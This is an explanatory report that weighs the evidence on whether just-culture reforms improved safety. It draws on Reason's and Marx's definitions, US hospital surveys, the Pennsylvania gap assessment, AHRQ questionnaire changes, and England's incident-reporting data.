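# Whether just-culture reforms measurably improved safety outcomes

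## What just culture is and how its effect on safety can be measured

Just culture is a policy of not punishing honest mistakes at work while still punishing reckless or malicious acts. Much of the practice comes from aviation, and hospitals and railroads later adopted it. Its advocates recommend it chiefly as a safety measure. They argue that staff who do not fear discipline will report what went wrong, and the organization can then fix the causes. Whether it reduces harm is hard to measure. The easiest thing to count is the number of reports, but that number rises when people become more willing to report, whether or not anyone is safer.

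### Origin and definition

James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester who studied accidents in hazardous industries, gave an early and influential account of just culture. In *Engineering a Safety Culture*, Reason (1997) described an atmosphere of trust in which an organization encourages and even rewards people who supply safety information, and everyone knows where the line falls between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour. Managers depend on the people doing the work to report errors and close calls (events that could have caused harm but did not) because those people see hazards first, but few will report them if doing so is likely to end in a reprimand. Reason (2000) made the same argument to doctors in *Human error*, published in the *BMJ*. The American Nurses Association's *Just Culture* credits the term to a 2001 report by David Marx, but Reason's book appeared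 four years earlier.

Just culture keeps blame for the few unsafe acts that are egregious, such as sabotage or working while drunk. Reason called a blame-free culture "neither feasible nor desirable", and workers would not take seriously a scheme that excused such acts. Colleagues usually know who the habitual rule-benders are, and are often the people they endanger. Reason guessed from experience, not from a count, that perhaps 90 percent or more of unsafe acts are blameless. To sort the rest, he borrowed Neil Johnston's "substitution test", in which the assessor considers whether someone else with the same training, seeing events as they unfolded, would probably have behaved the same way. If so, blaming the individual only hides a fault in the system.

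Marx, an aircraft engineer with a law degree, brought the idea to hospital executives. In *Patient Safety and the “Just Culture”* (2001), he also rejected blame-free reporting and asked where managers should draw the disciplinary line. He mainly objected to punishing staff according to the outcome of their errors. Until shortly before he wrote, one Texas hospital had given nurses 5 points for a medication error if the patient was unharmed and 70 if the patient died. A nurse with more than 55 points could be dismissed. Under that scheme, an intoxicated nurse whose error did no harm could keep her job, while a careful nurse whose slip killed a patient could lose hers.

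The 2001 primer sorted conduct into four overlapping categories: human error, negligence, recklessness and knowing violation of a rule. Marx later used three grades, which he explained in PSNet's *In Conversation with...David Marx, JD* (2007), an interview for a US government patient-safety site. Human error is inadvertent. At-risk behaviour is a shortcut whose risk the person does not see or wrongly believes is justified. Reckless behaviour is a conscious choice to take a substantial and unjustifiable risk. ECRI's *The Differences Between Human Error, At-Risk Behavior, and Reckless Behavior*, a guide for hospitals, recommends consoling people who make errors, coaching those who take shortcuts and disciplining those who are reckless.

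Three transfusion cases from Marx's primer fit these grades well.

- **Human error.** A technologist goes to fetch two units of blood that a patient had set aside for their own use. A colleague interrupts with a question, and she comes back with two units from other donors. A second technologist notices before the blood goes out.
- **At-risk behaviour.** A phlebotomist, whose job is to draw blood, knows that she must label tubes at the bedside. The patient is annoyed by the bright lights, so she turns them off and does the labelling at the nurses' station, where she picks up someone else's tube by mistake. The patient later has a moderately severe transfusion reaction.
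- **Reckless behaviour.** A technologist who is on bad terms with her supervisor skips a mandatory second check and forges a colleague's initials. The blood happens to be the right blood.

Only the phlebotomist's patient was harmed. A hospital that based punishment on outcomes would therefore discipline the phlebotomist and not the forger, which is the reverse of what Marx recommends.

The grades are easier to define than to apply. In *Classifying Unsafe Health and Care Behaviors in the Context of Just Culture*, Lorenzo, Gil-Hernández and colleagues (2026) showed video cases to 449 people in Spain, including health workers, managers and journalists. Participants' answers matched the researchers' classification 48.4 percent of the time, compared with about a third for guessing among three options. Agreement was higher for reckless conduct, at 67.4 percent. The research team set the reference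 answers by consensus, so the result shows disagreement more than error. Disagreement still matters, because a worker deciding whether to report has to predict how a manager will grade the act, and people also dispute who should do the grading.

Restorative just culture aims to repair trust and relationships. An organization that practices it finds out who was hurt and what they need, instead of judging how culpable the person involved was. The safety researcher Sidney Dekker contrasts this approach with retributive just culture in *Retributive and Restorative Just Cultures*. Two mental health services have tried the restorative approach.

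### From less punishment to less harm

Marx argued for leniency on the grounds that punishment deters people who choose a risk but has little effect on someone who never meant to err. He also quotes the drafters of the Model Penal Code, a template for US criminal law, who thought the threat of a penalty gives even inattentive people an extra motive to take care. If they are right, just culture gives up some deterrence in exchange for information, and harm could rise unless the information prevents more harm than the lost deterrence would have. Marx thought that experience elsewhere had more or less settled the matter, and wrote of "tremendous reductions in adverse events" in aviation and industrial safety, but gave no figures.

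For just culture to improve safety, less punishment must bring more reports, more reports must allow better analysis, better analysis must lead to corrective action (a change to equipment, procedure, training or rules), and corrective action must reduce harm. *Adverse event reporting and patient safety* (Kumah, 2025) describes much the same sequence in explaining how just culture makes patients safer. Any one of these steps can fail even if the others work.

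A written just-culture policy may not increase reporting, partly because it may not reduce punishment at all. The ECRI guide describes organizations that were quick to say they had a just culture while their personnel rules treated every knowing violation as reckless. Fear is also not the only thing that keeps people from reporting. Reason listed extra work, doubt that managers will act and a natural wish to forget the incident, although he ranked lack of trust above all of them.

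In the 2012 report *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*, the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) compared harm found in patients' records with what hospitals' own reporting systems contained. The systems held only about 14 percent of harm events among Medicare patients, who are mostly over 65. Administrators most often explained that staff had not perceived the other events as reportable, a problem that a promise not to punish does not address.

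The later links also look weak. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* (2025) examined how hospitals responded to harm events among patients discharged in October 2018. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, hospitals had captured 94 of the 266 events, 49 percent appeared in no reporting or surveillance system, and 16 percent were unclear. The inspectors had enough information to trace the response to 48 of the captured events. Hospitals had investigated 17 of these, and 11 of the investigations led to a change, so about three in four of the traceable events produced no change. These numbers are small, and the hospitals answered the survey in 2023, years after the events. Most of the captured events had come to light through record review or patient monitoring, which a more forgiving disciplinary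 policy would not obviously affect.

Finally, corrective action may not work. Some of the hospitals responded with staff training or closer monitoring, and neither is certain to prevent the next injury. Reason describes a Swedish workplace study in which workers suggested more improvements under a new incident-reporting scheme, but the accident rate did not fall significantly. In a follow-up, participants learned how to recognize and interpret critical incidents. Injuries became 56 percent less severe, but accidents were as frequent as before. The study mostly concerned accidents to individual workers, not the large organizational disasters that were Reason's subject, but it is evidence against treating more active reporting as proof of a safer workplace.

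### Why report counts cannot measure safety

The number of reports depends on two things at once:

*reports = harmful events × probability that each event is reported*

Just culture aims to make staff more likely to report harmful events. Reports should therefore rise if a reform works as intended, but they would also rise if it only made staff more willing to report while harm stayed the same or grew. For example, if 1,000 harmful events occur in a year and staff report one in ten, there are 100 reports. If staff then report two in ten, the number of reports doubles even though the number of harmful events is unchanged.

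| | Harmful events | Probability of a report | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the reform | 1,000 | 10% | 100 |
| After, if harm fell | 900 | 20% | 180 |
| After, if harm rose | 1,200 | 15% | 180 |

A manager who sees only the last column learns that reports rose by 80 percent, which is consistent with either 100 fewer harmful events or 200 more. To find the change in harm, the manager would have to divide the growth in reports by the growth in the probability that an event is reported. If that probability doubled, 1.8 ÷ 2 gives 0.9, a fall of a tenth in harmful events. If it rose by half, 1.8 ÷ 1.5 gives 1.2, a rise of a fifth. But nobody can learn the probability from the reports, because it depends on how many events went unreported. A drop in reports is just as ambiguous, since it could mean that there were fewer injuries or that staff have stopped reporting them.

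The percentages in the example are realistic. Besides the inspector general's 14 percent, *Incident reporting systems* (2016), a comparison of two hospital divisions, cites earlier research in which the reporting system contained only 15 percent of the incidents found by chart review. When reporting starts that low, it can double or triple without any change in what happens to patients. Raw counts of injuries also rise when a hospital treats more people, even if care is no worse, so evaluators want a harm rate, the number of harmful events per patient or other unit of activity.

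Reason's own evidence has this problem. He offered two signs that the reporting scheme at British Airways worked. Crews more than trebled their rate of filing safety reports between 1990 and 1995, and reports in the severe and high-risk categories fell by two-thirds between early 1993 and early 1995. The trebling could have happened whether safety was improving, worsening or unchanged. The fall in serious reports is more persuasive, because a serious event is presumably harder to leave unreported, but it is still a count of reports, and the airline assigned the risk categories.

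Howell, Burns and colleagues (2015), in *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?*, noted that government regulators in England used incident reports to assess hospitals, and Kumah still lists reporting rates among the indicators for judging a just-culture programme. A reporting rate (reports per worker, patient or unit of activity) is a fair test of whether people have become more willing to report. However, *Leadership and Organizational Responses After Patient Safety Incidents* (2026), a systematic review, found no study that tracked actual reporting frequency over time as a main outcome of how organizations respond to incidents.

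### Measures that do not depend on reports

An independent outcome measure counts harm without relying on anyone's willingness to report it. In hospitals, the most direct is chart review, in which trained reviewers search a sample of patients' records for injuries caused by care. The HHS inspector general's reviewers found that 27 percent of hospitalized Medicare patients suffered harm in October 2008. *Adverse Events in Hospitals* (HHS OIG, 2022) puts the figure for October 2018 at about a quarter. *Reconciling Safety and Safeguarding in Health and Social Care* (McCarthy, 2025) describes two national reviews in Ireland that found an adverse event in roughly one admission in eight, with little improvement between 2009 and 2015. Neither series isolates the effect of just culture, since both cover whole countries.

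Chart review is expensive, and its results depend on what the reviewers agree to count. *Patient safety indicators for England from hospital administrative data* (2008) cites reviews in which 4 to 16 percent of patients had an adverse event, so comparing rates across studies with different thresholds is close to meaningless. Reviewers can also find only what staff wrote down. If a policy makes staff more candid, their notes could become more candid too, and harm would seem to rise. Routine billing and discharge data are cheaper, but they depend on how hospitals code their cases.

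Deaths are hard to overlook, but most people who die in hospital die of the illness that brought them there, so a real reduction in deaths from error can go undetected in overall mortality. Comparisons of mortality also have to allow for how sick the patients were on arrival.

For airlines and railroads, the equivalent is the accident record. Officials learn of a crash or derailment whatever the crew thinks about discipline. But serious accidents are rare, and the safer the operator, the less its record can reveal. Reason reported that a passenger's risk of being in a fatal accident in 1995 ranged from 1 in 260,000 on the worst carriers to 1 in 11 million on the best. One of the safest airlines could go years without a fatal accident whether a reform improved safety or harmed it. Minor accidents are common enough to analyse, but someone has to decide which ones to record. British Airways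 partly solved these problems by scanning the flight recorder from each flight for manoeuvres outside safe limits. This provides plenty of data without anyone having to file a report, but it measures risky flying rather than injuries.

Every measure of safety has weaknesses. *What is the NHS Safety Thermometer?* (2012), which introduced a survey method for English hospitals, finds that existing approaches are not reliable enough, take too much time and do not detect change well enough when applied at scale. An evaluation may therefore find no effect because its measure was not sensitive enough to detect one.

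### Study designs

Even a perfect count of harm does not show what caused it to change. The simplest design, a before-and-after study, compares the same organization before and after the reform. Its main weakness is that it cannot separate the reform's effect from the effects of everything else that changed in the meantime. *Malpractice Claims and Incident Reporting* (2022) illustrates the problem, although it did not test a just-culture reform. Incident reports rose while malpractice claims fell, which is the pattern an advocate would hope to see, but the researchers noted that the COVID-19 pandemic, when hospitals cut back planned procedures, could also explain the trend. Organizations also often reform after an unusually bad year, which tends to be followed by a more ordinary one with or without a new policy.

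Many before-and-after studies in this field do not measure harm. *From blame to learning* (2026) evaluated just-culture training for head nurses by looking for effects on the nurses' perceptions, staff members' silence and error reporting. Better results on all of these would not show whether patients were safer.

Evaluators can estimate what would have happened without the reform by using a comparison group of similar sites that did not adopt it. If harm falls from 50 to 40 events per 1,000 patients at the reformed hospitals and from 50 to 45 at the others, the evaluator credits the reform with 5 of the 10 events avoided per 1,000 patients. This estimate assumes that harm would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both groups. But hospitals usually volunteer for just culture, and a hospital motivated to volunteer may well be improving its staffing or equipment at the same time.

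An interrupted time series uses many measurements, often monthly, from before and after the reform. The evaluator projects the earlier trend forward and checks whether the later figures depart from it, either in a sudden step or in a change of slope. This accounts for harm that was already falling, which a simple before-and-after comparison would wrongly count as a success. The evaluator still needs a series from comparison sites to separate the reform's effect from that of any other change in the same month. The method suits just culture rather badly because trust has no clear starting date, even when the new rule does. If staff take two years to believe that a manager will not punish them, the trend may show no visible break.

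## US hospitals that adopted just culture

*An Assessment of the Impact of Just Culture on Quality and Safety in US Hospitals*, by the physician Marc Edwards (2018), is the main attempt to test just culture across many American hospitals. Hospitals that said they had adopted the policy had no statistically significant advantage in safety records over hospitals that had not. The strength of this evidence against just culture depends largely on what the adopting hospitals had actually done.

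### Edwards's comparison

Edwards surveyed 457 hospitals about clinical peer review, in which doctors examine one another's cases, and 270 responded. Respondents at 211 hospitals said theirs had adopted just culture, and more than half thought its impact was positive. Edwards then checked these answers against Hospital Compare, a government website that published quality measures for individual hospitals, and against national results from a federal survey of hospital staff.

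Adopters did no better on the public measures. Edwards, quoted in Physician's Weekly (2018), reported no correlations "beyond what might be expected by chance alone", which suggests that a few measures did correlate with adoption. At the usual threshold for statistical significance, about one measure in 20 would appear to correlate with adoption even if there were no real association.

Adopting just culture also made no visible difference to peer review or to whether clinicians reported their own mistakes. Self-reporting was among the three main sources of cases for review at only 25 hospitals, and these were no more likely than the rest to have adopted just culture. That is a small group, but self-reporting is the first thing just culture is supposed to change. Edwards advised hospital leaders to be cautious about the model until someone proves that it works.

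Respondents at 33 hospitals, about one in six of the adopters, rated the impact of just culture as strongly positive, and these hospitals had a somewhat better peer review process. This does not show that just culture works where hospitals take it seriously, because both measures came from the same survey, and a respondent who thinks well of the hospital will tend to rate everything about it favourably. A well-run hospital might also have had good peer review all along and given just culture the credit. Even if the policy did nothing, some respondents would be enthusiastic about it, so sorting hospitals by enthusiasm would still produce apparent successes.

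The public measures are a better check on whether just culture helped, because respondents did not supply them. Edwards found no relationship between the impact respondents perceived and objective measures of hospital performance, according to the abstract quoted in Lean Blog's *Are Hospitals Not Getting Any Closer to Having “Just Cultures?”* (2018).

Edwards could easily have missed a small safety benefit. With 211 adopters and about 59 other hospitals, a simple comparison of averages has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of roughly 0.4 standard deviations, the gap between an average hospital and one that outperforms two-thirds of its peers. Comparing the 33 enthusiastic hospitals with all the others gives the same chance of detecting a difference of about 0.5 standard deviations.

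The public ratings are also coarse, because they cover whole hospitals and include measures such as deaths and readmissions, which reflect much besides the errors that staff might report. Edwards compared hospitals at a single point in time, so a hospital that adopted just culture because its record was poor would count against the policy even if its record had since improved. The comparison also didn't account for how long each hospital had used just culture.

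The largest doubt is whether the hospitals that reported adopting just culture had actually done so. Edwards relied on the word of a respondent at each hospital, and managers tend to view their hospital's culture more favorably than staff do. Edwards noted that managers rate their hospital's response to error about 20 percent higher than staff do.

### Declared and actual adoption

Pennsylvania has the best evidence on how much hospitals overstate their adoption of just culture. In 2007 the Pennsylvania Patient Safety Authority, a state agency, asked hospitals whether their policies on reporting adverse events incorporated just-culture principles. Of the 118 that responded, 70 percent reported at least some adoption, and 59 percent reported full implementation throughout the hospital.

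The agency doubted these figures and arranged a check with Outcome Engineering, the company run by David Marx. Barger, Marella and Charney (2011) report in *Gap Assessment of Hospitals’ Adoption of the Just Culture Principles* that many of the hospitals the agency approached conceded they might have exaggerated. Ten volunteered for the check, which took place in early 2011. At each, the patient safety officer reviewed a sample of policies, investigations and disciplinary records and answered 13 yes-or-no questions worth up to 22 points.

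One hospital scored 20. Six scored below 5, and the ten together earned 62 of a possible 220 points. Some of the individual answers are more revealing than the total:

| Finding from the document review | Hospitals, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Staff did not face discipline for human error unless they had also been reckless | 8 |
| The hospital consistently disciplined reckless choices | 6 |
| Discipline consistently depended on the employee's choice, whatever the harm | 3 |
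| Managers consistently consoled staff who made errors and examined the system around them | 3 |
| Written policies defined human error, at-risk behaviour and reckless behaviour | 1 |

Marx's main complaint about hospitals in 2001 was that they punished people according to the outcome of their mistakes. A decade later, only three of these ten hospitals could show that they had stopped.

Between 10 and 15 leaders at each hospital also rated 20 statements about its culture. The average hospital scored 9.56 out of 40, and the best scored 15.41. These answers seemed to conflict with the document review, in which eight safety officers had found that staff did not face discipline for honest errors. The leaders leaned slightly towards agreeing that managers disciplined employees for mistakes that might affect patients. The documents may not have recorded informal reprimands, or the leaders may have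 been thinking of more serious conduct.

Ten volunteers cannot represent a whole state, and some of the safety officers had volunteered because they already knew that their hospital fell short. Marx's company, which designed the test and helped to score it, also sold help with just culture, so it had some incentive to find room for improvement. A few questions were about vocabulary. A hospital lost a point if its disciplinary policy contained words such as "careless" or "negligent", which is weak evidence of how its managers treat people. Still, six scores were below 5 out of 22, which is too low for the vocabulary questions to explain.

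If Edwards's adopters resembled these hospitals, the comparison would have hidden most of any benefit. Suppose that just culture, properly practised, reduces harm by 10 percent, and that 30 percent of the declared adopters practise it while none of the other hospitals do. The average difference between the two groups would then be only 3 percent:

*difference between groups = true effect × (share of adopters practising it − share of non-adopters practising it)*

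If a tenth of the non-adopters also practised just culture without calling it that, the difference would shrink to 2 percent. Edwards's result is therefore better evidence of what hospitals gain by declaring a just culture than of what they would gain by practising one. The effect of a declaration still matters, because a typical hospital may achieve no more than that.

### What staff said about punishment

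Staff can judge better than managers whether a hospital still punishes mistakes. In 2004 the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), part of the US health department, released a safety culture questionnaire for hospital employees. One of its 12 areas was "nonpunitive response to error". According to AHRQ's *Using Just Culture To Improve Hospital SOPS Results* (2016), employees gave their opinion of three statements in this area: that staff feel their mistakes are held against them, that a report of an event feels like a complaint about the person and not the problem, and that staff worry about mistakes staying in their personnel file.

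All three statements describe a punitive workplace, so disagreeing counts as a positive answer. A hospital's score is the percentage of staff who disagree or strongly disagree, averaged over the three statements. If a hospital scores 45 percent, the other 55 percent includes neutral answers, but commentators often mistakenly read it as the share of staff who find their hospital punitive.

The score measures fear of punishment but not whether a hospital holds staff accountable for misconduct, which just culture also requires. A hospital that excused everyone, including the technologist who forged a colleague's initials, might score very well.

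AHRQ released the first national results, from 382 hospitals, in 2007. Its *Composite-level Comparative Results* put the average on this measure at 43 percent, the lowest of the 12 areas. American Medical News (2012) reported that about a fifth of hospitals had since improved their score, but 16 percent had got worse. *Hospital Survey on Patient Safety Culture* (Famolaro, Yount and colleagues, 2016) put the average at 45 percent across 680 hospitals, still the lowest of any area. Lean Blog reported that it had reached 47 percent by 2018.

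The next results appear to show a large improvement. *Surveys on Patient Safety Culture (SOPS) Hospital Survey 2.0*, by Famolaro, Hare and colleagues (2021), reported an average of 64 percent across 172 hospitals. The latest report that AHRQ lists, by Tyler, Yalden and Fan (2024), has the same title and covers 445 hospitals. *AHRQ hospital safety culture report shows high teamwork scores*, a summary by AONL, an association of nurse leaders, again gives the figure as 64 percent.

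| Release | Questionnaire | Average positive score |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Original | 43% |
| 2016 | Original | 45% |
| 2018 | Original | 47% |
| 2021 | Revised | 64% |
| 2024 | Revised | 64% |

Most or all of the jump came from the new questionnaire. AHRQ had planned the revision for years. It explained in a 2015 Federal Register notice, *Agency Information Collection Activities*, that the original questions tested for a "culture of blame" and that it wanted to move to a just-culture framework. The revised version drops the statement about personnel files, which had drawn the most negative responses of the three. It adds statements about whether the unit learns from errors instead of blaming individuals and whether staff involved in errors lack support. Respondents can also now answer "does not apply" or "don't know", and AHRQ excludes those answers from the calculation.

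AHRQ's *Introducing the New SOPS Hospital Survey 2.0* (2019) describes a trial that measured the effect of these changes directly. Researchers randomly assigned employees in 25 hospitals to different versions of the questionnaire. Those who received the new version gave their hospitals an average of 61 percent on response to error, while colleagues in the same hospitals who received the old version gave 43 percent. Random assignment makes the two groups comparable, so the 18-point gap comes from the questionnaire, not the hospitals. If the same gap applied nationally, the 64 percent scores of 2021 and 2024 would be about 46 percent on the old scale, roughly the same as in 2016 and 2018.

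An earlier draft, tested at 44 hospitals in 2017, had inflated scores even more. The designers had turned many of the negative statements into positive ones, and the score for one area of safety culture came out 40 points higher than on the original questionnaire. People tend to agree with whatever statement they are given, so AHRQ put negative statements back. An evaluator who compared a hospital's old and new scores without knowing how the questionnaire had changed could easily credit a just-culture programme with a large improvement that never happened.

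The score has thus barely moved over the long run, and Edwards concluded from this that a culture of blame persists. The averages are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because hospitals choose whether to submit their results and a different set does so each time. According to AHRQ's *SOPS Hospital Database* page, the results do not represent all US hospitals. Most of the hospitals in the 2021 release also surveyed their staff during the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic.

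The averages also include hospitals that had not adopted just culture. If four-fifths of hospitals had adopted it after 2007 and each had gained 10 points, the national average would have risen by about 8 points, but it rose by 4 between 2007 and 2018. If Pennsylvania was typical, though, many hospitals already considered themselves adopters in 2007, so the 2007 score already included any gains they had made. The trend is evidence against a large recent benefit from adoption as hospitals usually practise it, but it cannot rule out a benefit in the minority that changed how they discipline people.

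The University of North Carolina Medical Center, a hospital with about 850 beds, may belong to that minority. Its patient safety officer, Celeste Mayer, told AHRQ that it joined a just-culture programme with nine other hospitals in 2006 but took two years to approve a new disciplinary policy. The policy requires managers to follow a set procedure for judging an employee's conduct and to involve the employee relations department before a case approaches dismissal. New managers must also take training. The hospital's nonpunitive score was 39 percent in the 2008 survey and improved most in the next one, in 2009. Mayer led the effort and had no comparison group, and less fear among staff does not show that fewer patients were harmed. The timing is at least consistent with staff responding more to the change in rules than to two years of announcements. The hospital would probably have counted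 as an adopter on a questionnaire like Pennsylvania's during those two years, before its disciplinary policy had changed.

### The Truman Veterans Affairs hospital

A programme at the Truman VA Medical Center in Missouri produced more encouraging results. The Veterans Health Administration (VHA) tried out a package of safety reforms there from January 2016 to December 2018. *A High-Reliability Organization Framework for Health Care* (2022) compared Truman with all VHA facilities. Truman's safety-culture scores improved, and its staff reported more events that did little harm. Its complication rate and its standardized mortality rate, which adjusts for how ill patients are, both improved relative to the other hospitals. Its rate of serious safety events did not change relative to theirs.

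With mortality as an outcome and other VHA hospitals for comparison, this is considerably better evidence for a safety programme than most evaluations offer. As evidence for just culture it is weak, because just-culture training was one of ten components. The others were:

- a yearly safety assessment, a yearly culture survey and a yearly review of standard procedures
- yearly training in finding the root causes of accidents
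- daily rounds by hospital leaders and a monthly safety forum
- teamwork training for clinical units, yearly simulation exercises and improvement projects within units

Any of these components could have reduced deaths. Better teamwork in an operating theatre, for example, might prevent complications even if nobody changed their mind about punishment. All ten components were part of one package at one hospital, so no analysis of Truman's results can separate their effects. The components could also depend on one another. Training in root causes may be of little use if staff are too frightened to describe what happened, in which case just culture would matter a good deal even if it achieved nothing alone.

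Mortality and complications improved immediately, which suggests that something besides the just-culture reforms contributed, since reports and corrective action take time. The flat rate of serious events is harder to interpret because it may depend on how willing staff were to report them.

The VHA planned to extend the package to 18 more sites. If every site received the other nine components and a randomly chosen half also received the just-culture training, the comparison would isolate the training's effect. With nine hospitals in each group, though, only a large effect would be detectable. The evaluators concluded that the programme's impact on serious events and quality measures needed further study.

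### Safety-culture scores and patient harm

Other researchers have compared staff survey scores with patient outcomes, regardless of what hospitals say they adopted. Sorra, Zebrak and colleagues list several such studies of the original AHRQ questionnaire in *Advancing the Measurement of Patient Safety Culture*. Hospitals with better scores had fewer infections after colon surgery, fewer hospital-acquired conditions, fewer readmissions and lower rates of adverse events.

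These findings do not contradict Edwards, because hospitals with a good safety culture could well have less harm even if declaring a just culture does little to create one. The list's compilers helped develop the questionnaire. They cite the studies in a single sentence as evidence that it measures something worthwhile, and they don't give the size of the effects or discuss studies that found none. The studies also concern safety culture broadly, including staffing, teamwork and handovers between shifts, so a link between the overall culture and infections may have nothing to do with punishment.

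The correlation also does not show whether fear of blame or patient harm came first. Fear might cause harm by keeping problems hidden, but harm could also cause fear. Where patients are often injured, managers hold more investigations and more employees see a colleague get into trouble. Staff at a hospital with few accidents have fewer chances to see how their managers respond to one.

A third factor could also cause both better responses to error and better safety outcomes. In the 25 hospitals that tested the revised questionnaire, those that scored well on response to error also tended to score well on staffing and pace of work, with a correlation of 0.67 (where 1 would be a perfect match). Nurses who are not rushed probably make fewer mistakes and may also have calmer managers. Hospital size could also play a role. In 2016, Famolaro and colleagues found that hospitals with fewer than 50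 beds averaged 69 percent across all areas of the survey, against 61 percent for those with 300 to 399 beds. Small hospitals also generally send their most complicated cases elsewhere. Money may matter too, since studies listed by Sorra and colleagues link better culture scores to higher operating margins, and a profitable hospital can afford more staff and better equipment. Researchers can adjust only for the factors they have measured.

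So far, less evidence supports the revised questionnaire. In a study of 178 hospitals, patients reported better experiences of care at hospitals with better scores, but this doesn't show that those patients suffered fewer injuries.

The culture scores were more closely related to staff's other opinions than to the number of events they said they had reported. Across the same 25 hospitals, the score for response to error correlated at 0.84 with how staff rated the safety of their own unit. Its correlation with the number of events staff said they had reported was −0.17, too small to distinguish from zero in so few hospitals. Denny (2017), in *Medical Error Reporting and Patient Safety*, found a similar pattern in AHRQ's national data. Where employees feared retribution less and rated leadership and communication more highly, they also thought their unit reported close calls and harmless errors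 more often. The same factors had little positive relationship with the number of reports employees said they had filed themselves.

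## Hospital incident reporting and whether more reports meant less harm

England has the largest body of evidence on whether incident reporting makes patients safer. The National Health Service (NHS) has kept a national database of patient safety incidents since 2003, and staff have generally sent it more reports each year. Each employer decides whom to discipline, so the database is not a just-culture policy. But just culture is supposed to reduce harm mainly by increasing reporting, so if more reports lead to less harm, the effect ought to be visible in England.

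### England's national reporting system

The National Reporting and Learning System (NRLS) relied on staff to report incidents. A nurse who noticed a wrong dose, for example, would describe it in the hospital's own software and grade the harm on a five-step scale from none to death. The hospital later uploaded its reports in batches. In 2021–22 the median report reached the database 20 days after the event, according to NHS England's *Quarter 4 2025/26 (January, February, March 2026)*. Clinical teams reviewed every report of death or severe harm, and the NHS could issue a national alert if they spotted a new danger. Reporting was voluntary at first. Reporting of deaths and severe harm has been compulsory since 2010, according to *Learning from diagnostic errors to improve patient safety*, a study that used the database.

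According to Howell and colleagues, acute hospitals filed 66,931 reports between 2003 and 2005 and more than a million in 2013. Across all kinds of NHS care, staff reported 2,345,817 incidents for the year to March 2022, the last full year that NHS England's *NRLS national patient safety incident reports* (2022) covers. The system that replaced the NRLS received 804,069 reports in the first three months of 2026.

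NHS England attributes the growth in reports mainly to a better reporting culture and warns against reading it as a decline in safety. The warning is sound, but the growth is not proof of a better culture either, because rules and deadlines also affect how many reports hospitals submit. In the two years after reporting of deaths became compulsory in June 2010, reported deaths rose by 30 percent, from 698 to 912 a quarter, while reports of all kinds rose by 17 percent, according to *Patient-Safety-Related Hospital Deaths in England*. The new duty to report is a more likely explanation for the rise in reported deaths than an increase in deaths from errors. Monthly totals are even more erratic. The NRLS received 276,300 reports in May 2022 and 183,903 in June, according to NHS England's *NRLS to LFPSE Transition Report (January 2021 to December 2024)*. Hospitals had long uploaded large batches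 in May, just before the cut-off for official statistics.

Howell and colleagues also cite a 2007 check of patients' case notes at one hospital, which found that the NRLS contained only 5 percent of the errors that had caused harm. The number of reports could therefore have grown a great deal just because staff reported a larger share of errors.

Severe harm and deaths fell as a share of reported incidents, but this may not mean they became rarer. Between October 2008 and March 2009, severe harm made up 0.8 percent of incidents and deaths 0.4 percent, the trade publication Digital Health reported. By 2021–22 these shares had fallen to 0.3 and 0.2 percent. The total number of reports had roughly doubled since 2010, and if staff report many more minor incidents, the share of serious ones falls even when their number doesn't.

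Staff reported 6,872 cases of severe harm in 2021–22, 17 percent more than in the previous year, but 5,803 deaths, 8 percent fewer. The pandemic distorted both years, partly because COVID-19 infections that patients caught in hospital counted as safety incidents. NHS England advises against comparing them with earlier years. The mix of harm had been stable in the last two of those earlier years, according to NHS England (2020).

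A later change of software showed how easily the counts of serious harm can shift. In 2021 the NHS began moving to a new system, Learn from Patient Safety Events, which receives reports immediately. By July 2024 all NHS trusts, the public bodies that run English hospitals, had switched. The table compares monthly averages for January 2021 to September 2023, when most reports still went to the old system, with those for July to December 2024.

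| Recorded harm | Old system | New system | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 144,163 | 149,026 | +3% |
| Low | 52,780 | 68,544 | +30% |
| Moderate | 6,160 | 11,660 | +89% |
| Severe | 642 | 1,199 | +87% |
| Fatal | 558 | 1,273 | +128% |

NHS England thinks it unlikely that harm really rose this much. The old system allowed time to check the grade of harm before a report reached the database, whereas the new one takes in reports as staff enter them. Many staff were also new to the form and may have given less priority to recording minor incidents.

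In the English figures, recorded deaths more than doubled when the software changed. If a software change had instead lowered the count during a just-culture reform, the reform would have appeared highly successful. The fall in serious reports at British Airways is therefore also harder to trust.

Evidence from outside the database is also inconclusive. The commentary *A Safety-II Perspective on Organisational Learning in Healthcare Organisations* describes the NRLS as highly successful at collecting reports but cites long-term studies that found little sign of care becoming safer.

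### Reporting rates and deaths at individual hospitals

Comparing hospitals in the same year avoids most of the problems that new rules and software create. In early 2026, according to NHS England, acute trusts recorded between 9 and 124 incidents per 1,000 bed days (a bed day is one patient occupying a bed for one day). Patients at one trust are unlikely to face 14 times as many incidents as patients at another.

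Howell and colleagues tested whether hospitals that report more are safer, using reports from 2011. The median trust filed 5.87 reports per 100 admissions. The researchers compared each trust's reporting rate with patients' ratings of their care and with its Summary Hospital-level Mortality Indicator (SHMI), which divides deaths in hospital or within 30 days of discharge by the number expected from patients' age, diagnosis and other illnesses.

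Neither measure had a significant relationship with reporting, and the correlation between reporting and mortality was −0.01. With about 140 trusts, chance could shift a correlation by roughly 0.17 in either direction, so the data are consistent with a weak relationship but not a strong one. An earlier team had also found no link between reporting rates and hospital outcomes soon after the NRLS began, and attributed this to low reporting. By 2011 hospitals were reporting far more, but there was still no significant relationship.

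This result is only limited evidence against just culture. Hospitals can report more incidents because they are more dangerous or because they are more open, and since openness may help them learn from incidents, the two effects could cancel out. Overall mortality is also an imprecise measure of safety, and Howell and colleagues cite research in which SHMI was only weakly related to the proportion of deaths that were avoidable. The result is stronger evidence against treating a high reporting rate as a sign of safety, and the researchers advise against judging hospitals that way.

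The study gives modest support to the claim that less punishment brings more reports. Trusts whose staff said in the NHS staff survey that the organization punished people involved in incidents tended to have lower reporting rates (correlation −0.18). Reporting was higher where staff felt encouraged to report (0.26) and heard about changes that followed (0.20). These correlations are all weak, and perceived punishment accounts for only about 3 percent of the variation in reporting. The survey question closest to just culture, whether the trust treats staff involved in incidents fairly, was not significantly correlated with reporting (0.07).

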